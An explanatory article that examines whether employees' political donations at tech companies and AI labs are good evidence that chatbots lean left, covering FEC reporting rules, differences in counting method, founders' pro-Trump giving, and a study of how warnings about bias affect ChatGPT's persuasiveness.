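# Tech-worker political donations as evidence of ideological bias at AI labs

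## The argument from donations and the records behind it

US political campaigns have to report the names and employers of their larger donors, so anyone can add up how much a company's employees gave to each party. At most large technology companies, and at the laboratories that build AI models, the money goes mainly to Democrats. Some critics cite these donations as evidence that chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude lean left because the people who make them do.

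Wynton Hall, who wrote *Code Red*, a book on the political contest over AI, told Fox News Digital in March 2026 that AI's Silicon Valley architects lean left "and their lopsided political donations to Democrats underscore their ideological aims". Murray (2026), in *Google Gemini declares only GOP senators violate hate speech policy, zero Democrats*, reported the remark along with Hall's figure that 85% of the money donated by staff at Apple, Meta, Amazon and Google goes to Democrats. Murray does not give the election cycle or explain what Hall counted. Both matter because turning individual workers' gifts into a percentage for a whole company involves several rules and choices.

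### How a gift becomes part of a company total

The US Federal Election Commission (FEC), to which campaigns and political committees report their donors, does not require details of every gift. Under the rules in the FEC's *Individual contributions*, a House or Senate campaign must itemise a gift if it brings the donor's total for the election cycle above $200. An itemised gift appears in the records with the donor's name, address, employer and occupation. A Senate campaign therefore need not name an engineer who gives it $50 three times in a cycle.

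The threshold applies somewhat differently to online gifts. Gifts made through WinRed, the main Republican platform, or ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart, pass through a political action committee (PAC), which forwards them to the candidate the donor chose. The PAC reports every forwarded gift, whatever its size, but has to list the donor's employer and occupation only above $200, according to the FEC's *Earmarked contributions* (2018). Most of the agency's totals for individual giving include only itemised contributions, as the FEC's *Methodology* explains, so they mostly leave out the smallest donors.

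The employer field holds whatever the donor wrote there. According to the FEC's *Best efforts to document receipts*, a campaign must ask for the information when it solicits the gift and, if the donor leaves it out, ask once more within 30 days. If the donor still does not answer, the campaign must look in its own records, after which it has complied with the law even if the field stays empty. It does not have to check the donor's answer with the employer. One person may write "Google" and another "Alphabet", and a third may have changed jobs between two gifts, so anyone calculating a company total has to decide which entries to group together.

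None of the money that reaches candidates comes from the companies' own accounts. Direct corporate gifts to federal candidates have been illegal since 1907, as Justice Souter (2003) noted in a Supreme Court opinion that upheld the ban for nonprofit corporations. A company also may not use bonuses to reimburse employees for their contributions, according to the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute*. It may set up a corporate PAC, a committee that gives employees' voluntary contributions to candidates within legal limits. With some exceptions, the statute lets the company solicit only its stockholders, its executive and administrative staff, and the families of both. The company must tell employees that they can refuse without reprisal (text on GovInfo).

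Companies have more freedom outside candidates' own campaigns. They may pay their PAC's running costs and give corporate money to a super PAC, according to the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute to a party committee*. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. An individual may give a candidate only $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, but may give a super PAC any amount. A single investor can therefore outweigh thousands of employees in any total that includes super PAC money.

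Most of the company percentages in public debate come from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that sorts FEC records by donors' employers and publishes a total for each company. Its lists of top contributors combine money from each organisation's PAC, its "individual members, employees or owners", and those people's immediate families, according to OpenSecrets wording quoted in *No, these government agencies didn’t donate taxpayer money to Kamala Harris’ campaign* (Swann, 2024). Its company profiles also count the organisation's own money when it goes to outside groups, according to a guide from Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group. The totals also include money from subsidiaries and affiliates.

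Readers often mistake these totals for corporate giving. Swann checked a viral video that claimed taxpayers were funding Kamala Harris's campaign because the Defense Department was listed among her top contributors, with $213,460. The donors were people who worked for the department. PolitiFact looked into a rumour that the restaurant chain Olive Garden was funding Donald Trump's re-election. At the time, OpenSecrets showed $17,332 for Olive Garden's parent company, Darden, in the 2020 cycle. All of it came from individuals, and the $11,899 that went to candidates went only to Democrats.

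OpenSecrets defends grouping donations by employer by saying that clusters of gifts from one workplace are a "valuable — and unique" guide to where candidates get their money. In its notes on method, it says its researchers have, over many years, found enough correlation between individuals' gifts and their employers' political interests to be comfortable inferring those interests from the gifts. It also cautions that people who give more than $200, especially those who give the maximum, are more often top executives than lower-level employees.

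Independent research supports part of this. Edoardo Teso, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School, matched donation records to the job histories of 401,557 corporate leaders from 1999 to 2018. Kellogg Insight's *When Executives Donate to Politicians* (2020) reports that about 40.5% of them had donated, compared with fewer than 1% of Americans. Their donations partly followed their companies' business interests. Leaders were 11% more likely to donate to a member of Congress who had just joined a committee that mattered to their company, and 31% more likely to donate to sitting members in election cycles when their company was lobbying the federal government.

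This defence does not quite fit how critics use the data, because OpenSecrets reads the gifts as a sign of what an employer wants from government, while the critics read them as a sign of what employees believe. To the extent that a gift buys access for the company, it reveals less about the giver's convictions. Still, Teso attributed only 13% of the gap in giving between "policy relevant" legislators and the rest to a search for influence. He also studied executives and directors, and an engineer who gives $250 to a Senate candidate has much less to gain from access. For ordinary staff, reading a gift as a political preference seems reasonable.

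### The argument in use, 2023 to 2026

An early version of the argument appeared in Fox Business' *Who's behind ChatGPT?*, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot. The article reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given more than $500,000 to Democratic campaigns, and that ChatGPT would write a poem admiring Joe Biden but not one admiring Donald Trump. It also cited OpenSecrets figures showing that donations from employees of Twitter, Netflix and Alphabet, Google's parent company, went heavily to Democrats. Altman was the only OpenAI donor in the article, so it gave no evidence about the people who trained the model.

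Donors and product were more closely matched in *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024), which appeared in March 2024 after Google's Gemini was ridiculed for its pictures of Black Nazis and female popes. Block and Reingold cited the share of counted donations from Google employees that went to Democrats in 2020, 88%, as a sign that the company had long been progressive. Most of their evidence was testimony. Former employees described pressure over hiring and a requirement to list the "DEI impact" (diversity, equity and inclusion) of small software fixes. A former researcher at Google Brain, one of the company's AI groups, told them that "the model is just a reflection of the people who trained it". Google's investment arm called one former employee's account of its hiring baseless.

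Elon Musk, who owns the rival AI company xAI, said much the same that month without citing donation figures. ETV Bharat reported a post in which he wrote of Gemini, "AI mirrors the mistakes of its creators." In September 2024 he did cite donations, arguing that bias gets in "even with the best of intentions", but he was talking about search engines and web browsers, not AI models.

In 2025 the argument turned to Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and focused on financial backers rather than employees. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* challenged the Trump administration's decision to approve the company as a federal vendor. The $174 million came from Anthropic's investors, board members and chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave about $214,000. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, gave $38 million to a single super PAC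 that backed Harris. The total doesn't include a separate figure for the researchers who build Claude.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, took up the theme that October in a public quarrel with Reid Hoffman, a Democratic donor whose venture firm had invested in Anthropic. Sacks accused the company of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. He also said it was probably no coincidence that "the biggest Democrat mega-donors in tech" had close ties to the firm, according to Harbath (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analysis that Harbath says Claude drafted and she edited and fact-checked. Amodei replied that several studies had found Claude no more biased than its competitors. Sacks denied that he was targeting the company, according to Nolan (2025),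 in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. His main complaint was about the laws Anthropic lobbied for, and investors' donations are more relevant to that complaint than to how a chatbot answers questions.

Hall's interview followed in March 2026 and returned to employees. By May the argument had extended to outside groups. Lucas (2026), in *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, traced the funding of three groups that give Anthropic feedback on Claude's election safeguards and found that some of it came from large left-leaning donors. Lucas also reported conservative funding for one of the three and libertarian-leaning grants to another. Anthropic answered that its partners' funding and affiliations "span the political spectrum" and that it tests each model for bias before launch.

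### Bias by design and bias by default

These critics make different accusations. Hall writes of "ideological aims" and Sacks of an "agenda", which imply that someone at the company wants the models to favour one side. Donations are evidence of motive for that accusation, but proof would have to come from elsewhere, such as internal instructions or training guidelines that treat the parties differently.

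Musk's version does not depend on such a motive. In it, people who mostly agree with one another make thousands of small judgements about which answer is fair or which joke is offensive, and none of them notices the slant. The donations are a sign of that uniformity. The Google Brain researcher made a similar point when he attributed the model's behaviour to "a series of decisions that humans have made". Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said of Gemini's leftward lean that "that's not our intention". His statement denies the kind of charge Hall makes, but it is consistent with Musk's version.

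The version of the argument in which the bias is unintended is stronger. It requires fewer assumptions about the people involved and can hold even at companies that sincerely try to be neutral. It is also harder to refute, since no memo or denial counts against it, so it depends more on evidence about how the models behave.

### The premises

Either version relies on the same chain:

1. Donors at the AI companies lean Democratic.
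2. Those donors resemble the rest of the staff.
3. The staff who shape the models share the lean.
4. Their lean passes into the models' answers.

If all four hold, the models lean left and the politics of the staff is at least part of the reason.

FEC records can show whether the donors lean Democratic, provided that the analysis counts people as well as dollars and separates lab staff (the employees of a company that builds AI models) from founders, executives, board members and investors. The two groups can favor opposite parties. *Elon Musk's employees don't share his politics* (Jones, 2024) reported that in the 2024 cycle workers at X, Tesla and SpaceX gave overwhelmingly to Democrats, while Musk, who runs all three, spent more than $75 million on Trump and other Republicans. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) describes a similar split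 at OpenAI.

Donation records cannot show what non-donors think. To learn whether donors resemble their colleagues, a researcher would need a source that covers both groups, such as an anonymous staff survey or employee lists matched to voter registration records. Voter files would still miss foreign nationals on staff, who cannot legally vote in federal elections or donate to them.

A company like Google also employs many people who don't work on AI models. The critics' case concerns those who choose the training data, write the rules for a model's conduct and run its post-training, which follows the initial training on text and shapes how the model answers people. The occupation field does little to identify them, since "software engineer" could describe someone working on Gemini or Google Maps. Matching the author lists of the companies' technical reports to FEC records would identify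 them better, but would still leave out the outside contractors who rate models' answers.

The hardest part of the argument to test is whether the staff's politics influence the model's answers. One approach is to score the political lean of different companies' models on a stated test and see whether it varies with the politics of their staff. Scoring the same model before and after post-training would show more, because much of the staff's judgement enters at that stage. The best test would be an experiment in which a group of Democratic raters and a group of Republican raters each trained a copy of the same model.

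Any of these tests would have to account for a cause Hall himself proposes. He argues that developers train the models on outlets such as *The New York Times*, *The Atlantic* and Reuters, and largely leave out conservative ones. If he is right, a model could lean left regardless of how its engineers vote, unless their politics guided the choice of outlets.

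## Employee giving to Democrats and the turn of some founders toward Trump

The Democratic lean of donors is the argument's easiest premise to check, and there is little doubt about it at the large technology companies. In *Workers at several large US tech companies overwhelmingly back Kamala Harris*, McLymore (2024) used OpenSecrets data to compare what people at five companies had given to the two presidential campaigns by September 2024.

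| Company | Gifts to Harris | Gifts to Trump | Harris's share of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet (Google) | $2.16 million | about $55,000 | 97–98% |
| Microsoft | $1.1 million | $88,000 | 93% |
| Amazon | $1 million | $116,000 | 90% |
| Apple | $861,000 | $44,000 | 95% |
| Meta | $835,000 | $25,000 | 97% |

The totals combine donations from employees, owners and their immediate families. McLymore put Alphabet's ratio at nearly 40 to 1 against Trump, which implies about $55,000 for him. The law caps what one person may give a campaign, so no billionaire could have produced these totals alone, and Alphabet's $2.16 million must have come from at least 300 people.

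Amazon is the second-largest employer in the US, and many of its employees work in warehouses. Sarah Bryner, OpenSecrets' research director, told Reuters that most donations come from corporate employees, who have more money to spare than a typical warehouse worker or cashier. That probably makes the Amazon figure more useful to the critics, since the people who train AI models also work in offices. Not every large company's workers favored Democrats. Walmart's had given Trump $144,000, about $14,000 more than they gave Harris.

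### Earlier cycles and the source of the 85% figure

Tech workers' donations favoured Democrats before today's chatbots existed. In the 2016 race, workers at 20 technology companies gave Hillary Clinton about $4.4 million in itemised contributions and Trump $146,000, according to BuzzFeed News' *Clinton Receives Thirty Times As Much Tech Cash As Trump*. Four years later, Joe Biden raised about $15 million from employees of Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech political donations flowed to Biden as employees spurned Trump*.

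The Democratic share tends to be lower when the figures cover more than the presidential race, and it depends heavily on the method. The Markup's *Big Tech’s Year of Big Political Spending* (2020) put the Democratic share of all employee donations in the 2020 cycle at 88% for Google, 84% for Apple and 77% for both Facebook and Amazon. The Information found that only 5% of employee giving at the same four companies went to Republicans in that cycle. These figures can both be right if some of the money went to neither party, for instance to a company's own PAC.

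The Information's main finding was that the Republican share of employee giving at the four companies rose from 8% in 2018 to 15% in the 2022 midterms. Hall's figure of 85% to Democrats probably comes from this analysis, because he named the same four companies and 85% is exactly what remains after the 15% Republican share. This evidence is circumstantial, since Murray's article doesn't give Hall's source.

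If that is the source, Hall was using a figure more than three years old, from an article headlined "Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right". He would also have counted every dollar that did not go to Republicans as a donation to Democrats. Newer data still broadly support his claim. About 80% of donations from the communications and electronics sector went to Democrats in the 2024 cycle, and the ratio was similar at Google and Microsoft, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley’s Swing to the Right* (2025).

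The Republican shares of 5%, 15% and perhaps 20% are weak evidence that tech workers are drifting steadily to the right, because the first two figures cover four companies and the last covers a whole sector. The Information's comparison of two midterms is better evidence of a shift, and it shows a small one, from 8% in 2018 to 15% in 2022.

### The founders and investors who backed Trump

The shift toward Trump at the top of the industry involved much more money. Musk became an outspoken Trump supporter after the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024 and then spent about $290 million backing him, according to *Big Tech Embraces Trump*, a report by Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the industry. Minkin (2025), in *Big Tech Spent Record Sums on Lobbying Last Year*, put Musk's gifts to pro-Trump groups at more than $250 million.

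Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave more than $5 million to groups backing Trump, by Public Citizen's count. His partner Ben Horowitz gave $2.5 million to a pro-Trump super PAC and later gave the same amount to one backing Harris. Sacks, then a venture capitalist, gave $400,000 to pro-Trump super PACs and hosted a fundraiser that raised $12 million. Fox Business' *Tech heavyweights and rank-and-file divided on Trump vs Harris* also named Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the twins who founded the cryptocurrency exchange Gemini, which is unrelated to Google's model.

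Their reasons, as reporters summarised them, were mostly about business. McLymore wrote that Musk, Andreessen and Horowitz cited Trump's positions on the economy, taxes and big business, and that other tech leaders resented the Biden administration's opposition to mergers and its tightening of data privacy rules. The Wall Street Journal report also cited Biden's regulation of cryptocurrency and AI. Complaints about "woke" chatbots usually concern race, gender and the treatment of individual politicians, and a founder could switch parties over merger policy without changing his views on those subjects.

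More of the industry's leaders gave money to Trump's inaugural committee after the election. Minkin reported that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft each gave $1 million. The ban on corporate gifts to candidates does not cover inaugurations. Employees at all four companies had favoured Harris by about nine to one or more. Altman and Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, also gave $1 million each. Public Citizen counted $35 million from technology companies and executives, excluding cryptocurrency firms, out of a record total of $239 million.

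*Robo-Trump*, an earlier Public Citizen report (Claypool, 2025), listed even Anthropic, at $50,000, among the donors to Trump's inauguration and the new White House ballroom.

### Brockman's gifts

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna made the largest Republican gift from anyone at OpenAI, giving $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, during the 2025–26 cycle. They gave another $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation. Both figures appear in Sing Tao Daily's *AI高層政治捐款積極 兩黨皆涉足* (2026), which summarizes a San Francisco Chronicle analysis. According to that analysis, the couple gave more than Anthropic and OpenAI's other executives combined.

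Only the MAGA Inc. money is plainly partisan. PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?* uses FEC data to show that the group's outside spending on the 2026 congressional races was $44.1 million, all of it opposing Democrats or supporting Republicans. Leading the Future backs candidates of both parties if they favour the AI industry. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* that one of its two leaders had worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and the other for the Republican Mitt Romney's campaign.

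Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give it $50 million, half of it in 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that the group did not receive the second half in the first six months of the year. In June Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he felt "terrible" about the distraction the group had caused and had "no plans to donate more at this time". Some employees had criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, less than a hundredth of what the Brockmans had already given Leading the Future.

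### How far the money moved

Several of the industry's biggest donors stayed with the Democrats. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Dustin Moskovitz each gave them more than $55 million in the four years to September 2024 (Brice and Rapp, 2024, *Where Silicon Valley is spending its millions in political donations, charted*). Hoffman was also among more than 100 venture capitalists who signed a public letter for Harris in August 2024. Reed Hastings, then the chief executive of Netflix, and his wife Patty Quillin were already large donors in 2020, when The Markup put their gifts at $4.9 million.

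Claypool counted $764.5 million in political spending by 13 technology investors, executives and firms during the 2024 cycle and most of 2025, including some money they had only pledged. Donors he classed as Republican accounted for 74% of the total.

Two entries dominate that result. Musk accounts for $351 million and Jeffrey and Janine Yass, investors in TikTok's parent company ByteDance, for $116 million. Without them, the Republican donors on Claypool's list spent about $101 million and the Democratic donors about $103 million. Andreessen accounts for $93.6 million of the remaining Republican money, though Public Citizen found that he gave only about $5 million to groups backing Trump. Claypool assigned each donor's entire spending to one label, but Andreessen's firm is a major funder of cryptocurrency and AI super PACs that support candidates of both parties. The list shows that a few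 very rich donors spent heavily, but it is weak evidence that tech investors as a class changed sides.

### Conviction, business interest and the gap with staff

The evidence for a change of conviction is strongest for Musk. He spent more than ten times what Meta, the biggest lobbying spender on Claypool's list, spent on federal lobbying in the first three quarters of 2025. A businessman who only wanted access could have had it for far less. Horowitz fits this explanation poorly. He gave equal sums to super PACs on opposite sides of a presidential race, so he was probably not expressing a settled view of the candidates.

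Business interest is a better explanation for Horowitz, and an even better one for the inaugural gifts. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, gave nothing to Trump's campaign. After the election he spoke of helping Trump because "he seems to have a lot of energy around reducing regulation", as quoted by Public Citizen. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) describes an industry that supports friendly candidates "regardless of political affiliation". It reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated groups ahead of the 2026 midterms.

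Corporate PACs gave to both parties well before some founders turned toward Trump. In 2020, at least 77% of employee donations at Google, Amazon and Facebook went to Democrats, but the three companies' PACs split their money almost evenly between the parties, according to The Markup. Andrew Mayersohn, a researcher at the organisation behind OpenSecrets, told The Markup that business PACs probably give mainly to get access to important members of Congress.

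It is hard to tell whether a donor is acting from conviction or financial interest. A venture capitalist who owns cryptocurrency companies may sincerely believe that Biden's rules were bad for the country and also expect to make money from their repeal. His donation would look the same either way. His motive may not matter much to the question of whether models are biased, because regulation of his investments has little to do with the subjects on which critics test chatbots.

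Critics have cited executives' and investors' gifts to Democrats as evidence of bias, including Altman's in 2023 and those of Anthropic's backers in 2025. By the same reasoning, Brockman's $25 million for MAGA Inc. should count as evidence that ChatGPT leans right. The critics' best answer is to rely only on employees' donations, which would make their argument narrower but more consistent. Engineers and policy staff make the detailed choices that shape a model's answers, and the company figures suggest that employees who donate were about as Democratic in 2024 as in 2016.

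Defenders of the companies can reply that founders and presidents choose the staff, set priorities and can overrule decisions they dislike. If so, a company whose leaders have moved toward Trump faces some pressure from the right, whatever its engineers think. Musk and the donating employees at his companies favour opposite parties, so his chatbot Grok is a useful case for testing whether a model's politics resemble the owner's or the employees'.

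### One executive's record in two opposite warnings

Altman's donations can be cited as evidence of a lean toward either party. The gifts that critics cited in 2023 went to Democrats. In December 2024, he announced a $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund and said that Trump "will lead our country into the age of A.I." Tools for Humanity, a startup he co-founded, then gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., according to Public Citizen. Sing Tao Daily reported that Altman himself gave $17,100 to Democrats and $14,000 to Republicans in the 2025–26 cycle.

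DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, used this mixed record in an experiment. Between December 2025 and January 2026 they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one such belief for three rounds with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1), which the researchers had instructed to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

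Before the conversation, they randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group saw no warning. Another read a general caution that AI systems can't be perfectly neutral. In a third, Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data skewed liberal, and Democrats read that it skewed conservative.

The last group read a similar warning about training data, along with details about Altman. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and given $200,000 to help re-elect Biden, and they saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticized the Democratic Party, and they saw a photograph of him with Trump at the White House. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only true statements and real photographs.

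Both partisan warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points (23% less) after the warning about training data alone and by 0.86 points (28% less) after the one that included Altman. The share of people who gave up the belief entirely dropped from 34.4% with no warning to 22.1% with the Altman version. The general caution made no detectable difference. People who read about Altman also wrote more to ChatGPT and argued back more, so they were still paying attention.

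Most of the effect appeared without any mention of Altman. The margins of error for the two reductions, 9–35% and 16–40%, overlap so much that mentioning his record may have added nothing. The Altman version also made a firmer claim, that skewed data "causes" slanted answers rather than "may cause" them, so even a clear difference between the versions would not have isolated the effect of his donations and remarks.

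The warnings described the same model as leaning in opposite directions, yet they worked on supporters of both parties, with no statistically significant difference between the two groups. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test whether ChatGPT was biased, and they told participants afterwards that research on the direction of any bias was still inconclusive. A Democrat or a Republican who sees only half of Altman's record can come to distrust ChatGPT without learning anything about how it answers political questions.

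## What a company's donation total says about its staff

Only some of a company's employees donate, and many company totals also include donations from people who don't work there. To infer the staff's politics from such a total, an analyst has to decide which donations and donors to count and how closely the donors resemble their colleagues, and these choices can change the answer a great deal.

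### Alphabet's 62% and 94%

GovPredict, a political data company, calculated that 94% of the money Alphabet's employees donated in 2016 went to Democrats. The Blaze's *Study* gives the totals as $5.8 million for Democrats and $403,000 for Republicans. The Blaze's *The top 10 recipients of Google 2020 election donations* includes OpenSecrets figures that put the Democratic share of all Alphabet money in the 2016 cycle at only 62%.

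OpenSecrets and GovPredict have nearly the same figure for donations to Democrats, which OpenSecrets puts at $5.7 million. But OpenSecrets' total of $9.2 million also includes $2.07 million for Republicans, about five times GovPredict's figure, and $1.4 million that went to neither party.

Google's corporate PAC, NetPAC, is part of the explanation, because OpenSecrets includes PAC money and GovPredict set out to count employees' own gifts. ProPublica's *Google Inc. Netpac* lists $2.18 million in NetPAC spending for that cycle. NetPAC has split its donations about evenly between the parties since 2012, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles political donors and advocacy groups. The table below subtracts the non-party money from OpenSecrets' figures, then the PAC's spending, assuming each party got half of that spending.

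| What is counted, Alphabet 2016 | To Democrats | To Republicans | Democratic share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenSecrets, all money | $5.72 million | $2.07 million | 62% |
| Without non-party money | $5.72 million | $2.07 million | 73% |
| Also without the PAC's spending | $4.63 million | $0.98 million | 83% |
| GovPredict, employees' gifts | $5.8 million | $0.40 million | 94% |

These two adjustments account for about 21 of the 32 points. The estimate is rough because some of the PAC's spending went to overheads or to committees that OpenSecrets may already have counted as non-party.

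Differences in method could explain the rest. GovPredict sorted 1,105 committees by party and labelled some by hand, so it counted the League of Conservation Voters Action Fund, an environmental group, as Democratic. According to Bickley's *Guess Which Party Gets An Overwhelming Amount Of Google Employee Donations*, GovPredict's database also covers state and local committees. OpenSecrets' broader total may include some company money, and the Tech Transparency Project's *Google's Support for Hillary Clinton* reports that Google had "spent heavily to woo Republicans" in those years.

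The two figures may also cover different periods. GovPredict found $1.6 million in gifts to Republicans from 2014 to 2017, and about $1.2 million of that falls outside its 2016 figure. If GovPredict's "2016" means the calendar year, its figure leaves out gifts from 2015 that OpenSecrets counts in its 2016 cycle.

The 94% figure is more useful for judging the politics of ordinary staff, because a PAC's gifts follow the company's strategy. PAC gifts also lowered the Democratic share at Amazon, Google, Facebook and Apple. Workers there gave more than 80% of $2.4 million to Democrats during the 2016 campaign, but the share fell to 60% with the corporate PACs included, according to Benton Institute's *Tech cash skews to Democrats*.

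### Anthropic's 99.8%

Breitbart reported that 99.8% of $200 million in donations linked to Anthropic went to Democrats. Of that money, $110 million came from Dustin Moskovitz, an investor, and $20 million from Reed Hastings, a board member. Breitbart put donations from the company's employees at $998,000, with 82% going to Democrats.

Employees therefore supplied about half of one percent of the money. If they had given every dollar to Republicans, the headline figure would still have been above 99%. Hastings's donations are also weak evidence about the company because he made them before joining its board in May 2025, as the Washington Examiner noted.

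Others have since applied the percentage to different groups of donors. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, applies it to Anthropic's "founder, board, and employee" donors, which leaves out investors such as Moskovitz. Moynihan (2026) uses the same description in *Anthropic’s historic IPO will flood billions to Dems*. In *The $43 Billion Machine*, however, the Bull Moose Project applies the percentage to more than $611 million from a wider network that includes Moskovitz, Reid Hoffman and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In all versions, a few very large donors can outweigh everyone who works at Anthropic.

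The 82% figure is much closer to the evidence the critics need, but it is still a share of dollars, and a handful of people give most of the money at AI labs.

### Dollars and people

OpenAI is the clearest case. Transformer found that its employees had made 162 donations to political campaigns by the end of March 2026, worth a little over $300,000. Even if all of that money had gone to Democrats, adding Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc. would cut the Democratic share of the company's total to about 1%, while hardly changing the number of donors.

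Employees of Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, gave at least $320,000 to federal races in 2025 and 2026. Pho and Waldron, writing for Mission Local, found that one software engineer gave $250,000 of it. That donation went to Public First, a bipartisan group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, so a party count should not treat it as Democratic.

Anthropic's figures depend just as much on how an analyst treats groups like Public First. Transformer's election tracker, which covers only candidates and committees involved in the political fight over AI, lists $5.29 million from individuals at the company. Seven people, including Dario Amodei, gave about three-quarters of it through donations to Public First and to Dream NYC, a super PAC that backed one Democratic candidate. Sorting the tracker's recipients by party gives three different answers:

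- Democrats received 32% of all the money, because two-thirds went to bipartisan groups.
- They received 94% of the money that went to candidates or groups on one party's side.
- They received all of the $780,000 that went directly to candidates.

A single large gift can also move the employee figure. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. Adding that gift to Breitbart's $998,000 would cut the Democratic share from 82% to 66%, even though it reflects only one person's politics.

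Federal records also miss gifts to state campaigns. Paviour, in *Anthropic employees donate $470K to Xavier Becerra*, reported that about a dozen Anthropic employees gave roughly $470,000 to Becerra, a Democrat running for governor of California. Beale (2026), in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, reported further gifts while Massachusetts lawmakers were considering AI safety rules. Together, these state gifts equal more than half the amount that Transformer found in federal donations by the end of March, which was $880,000.

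An outdated employer listing can shift a small company's total. Transformer found that $17,500 in donations listed under OpenAI, nearly 6% of the OpenAI total, came from someone who had left for Anthropic in 2024.

### From donors to the rest of the staff

Transformer put the average per Anthropic donor at just over $12,500, which implies that about 70 people gave the $880,000. That would be 2.8% of a staff of 2,500, or less than 2% of a staff of 4,000. The three largest donors together gave about a third of the money. The median donor gave $6,500, close to the legal limit for gifts to a single candidate.

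The employees who donate are unusual. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that they are "a subset of workers that have strong political opinions" and the information and money to act on them. Transformer suggested that effective altruism, a movement that encourages giving where it is expected to do the most good, may partly explain the size of the gifts.

A small group of donors can still be politically representative of a company's staff if supporters of both parties are equally likely to give. A party whose supporters are more likely to give will be overrepresented among the donors.

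Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 750 are Democrats and 250 are Republicans. If 12% of the Democrats and 4% of the Republicans donate, the lab will have 90 Democratic donors and 10 Republican ones. Democrats would then make up 90% of the donors but only 75% of the staff. The two percentages would match only if Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to donate.

More generally, let *d* be the Democratic share of donors, and let *k* be how many times as likely a Democratic employee is to donate as a Republican one. Among employees who support one of the two parties, the Democratic share is *d* / (*d* + *k*(1 − *d*)).

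| Democrats' likelihood of giving, compared with Republicans' | Staff share if 80% of donors are Democrats | If 90% are | If 97% are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 80% | 90% | 97% |
| Three times as high | 57% | 75% | 92% |
| Nine times as high | 31% | 50% | 78% |

Donation records can't be used to calculate *k*, but there are reasons to think it is above one at an AI lab. A Republican in a mostly Democratic office may not want a public record that lists their employer next to a Republican campaign. Requests for donations also spread through social networks, and in 2026 those that reached lab staff were mostly for Democratic candidates. But for an evenly divided staff to produce a 90% Democratic share, *k* would have to be nine, which is a lot to assume.

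Using voter registrations avoids this problem, since many more people register than donate. Justin Frake, Reuben Hurst and Max Kagan built *VRscores*, a public dataset that links voter registrations to online worker profiles from 2012 to 2024. It covers 24.5 million workers at more than 534,000 employers, far more than donation-based measures can cover. Researchers can use its scores for each employer to compare a company's registered Democrats and Republicans with its donors.

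Registration data also have gaps. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) used a similar method on 12.2 million LinkedIn profiles and found a voter record for 41.5% of them. It covered only the 33 states that record party registration, so it left out Washington, where Microsoft and Amazon are based.

### Why lab staff gave in 2026

Much of the labs' giving in the 2026 cycle was about AI regulation. The top two recipients of direct gifts from Anthropic's employees were Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote his state's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Scott Wiener, who led the campaign for a similar law in California, SB 53. Both are Democrats who were running for Congress. Mission Local counted the number of donors as well as the amount given.

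| Employees of | Gifts to Bores | Gifts to Wiener |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $254,000 from 45 people | about $200,000 from 34 people |
| OpenAI | $86,000 from 16 people | $93,000 from 17 people |

Bores was running in a Democratic primary. Leading the Future, the super PAC that Brockman helps fund, spent $6 million against Bores through an affiliate. Fortune (2026) described the race as the only one so far in which the two sides of the AI industry's argument over regulation had fought each other. OpenAI's president and some of its employees took opposite sides, but sorting their donations by party would not reveal what they disagreed about.

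Alex Turner, a former DeepMind safety researcher, donated to Wiener partly because no US law required AI labs to report cybersecurity incidents to the federal government. "Congress should know about it," he told Mission Local. Someone could hold that view and be conservative on taxes, immigration or abortion.

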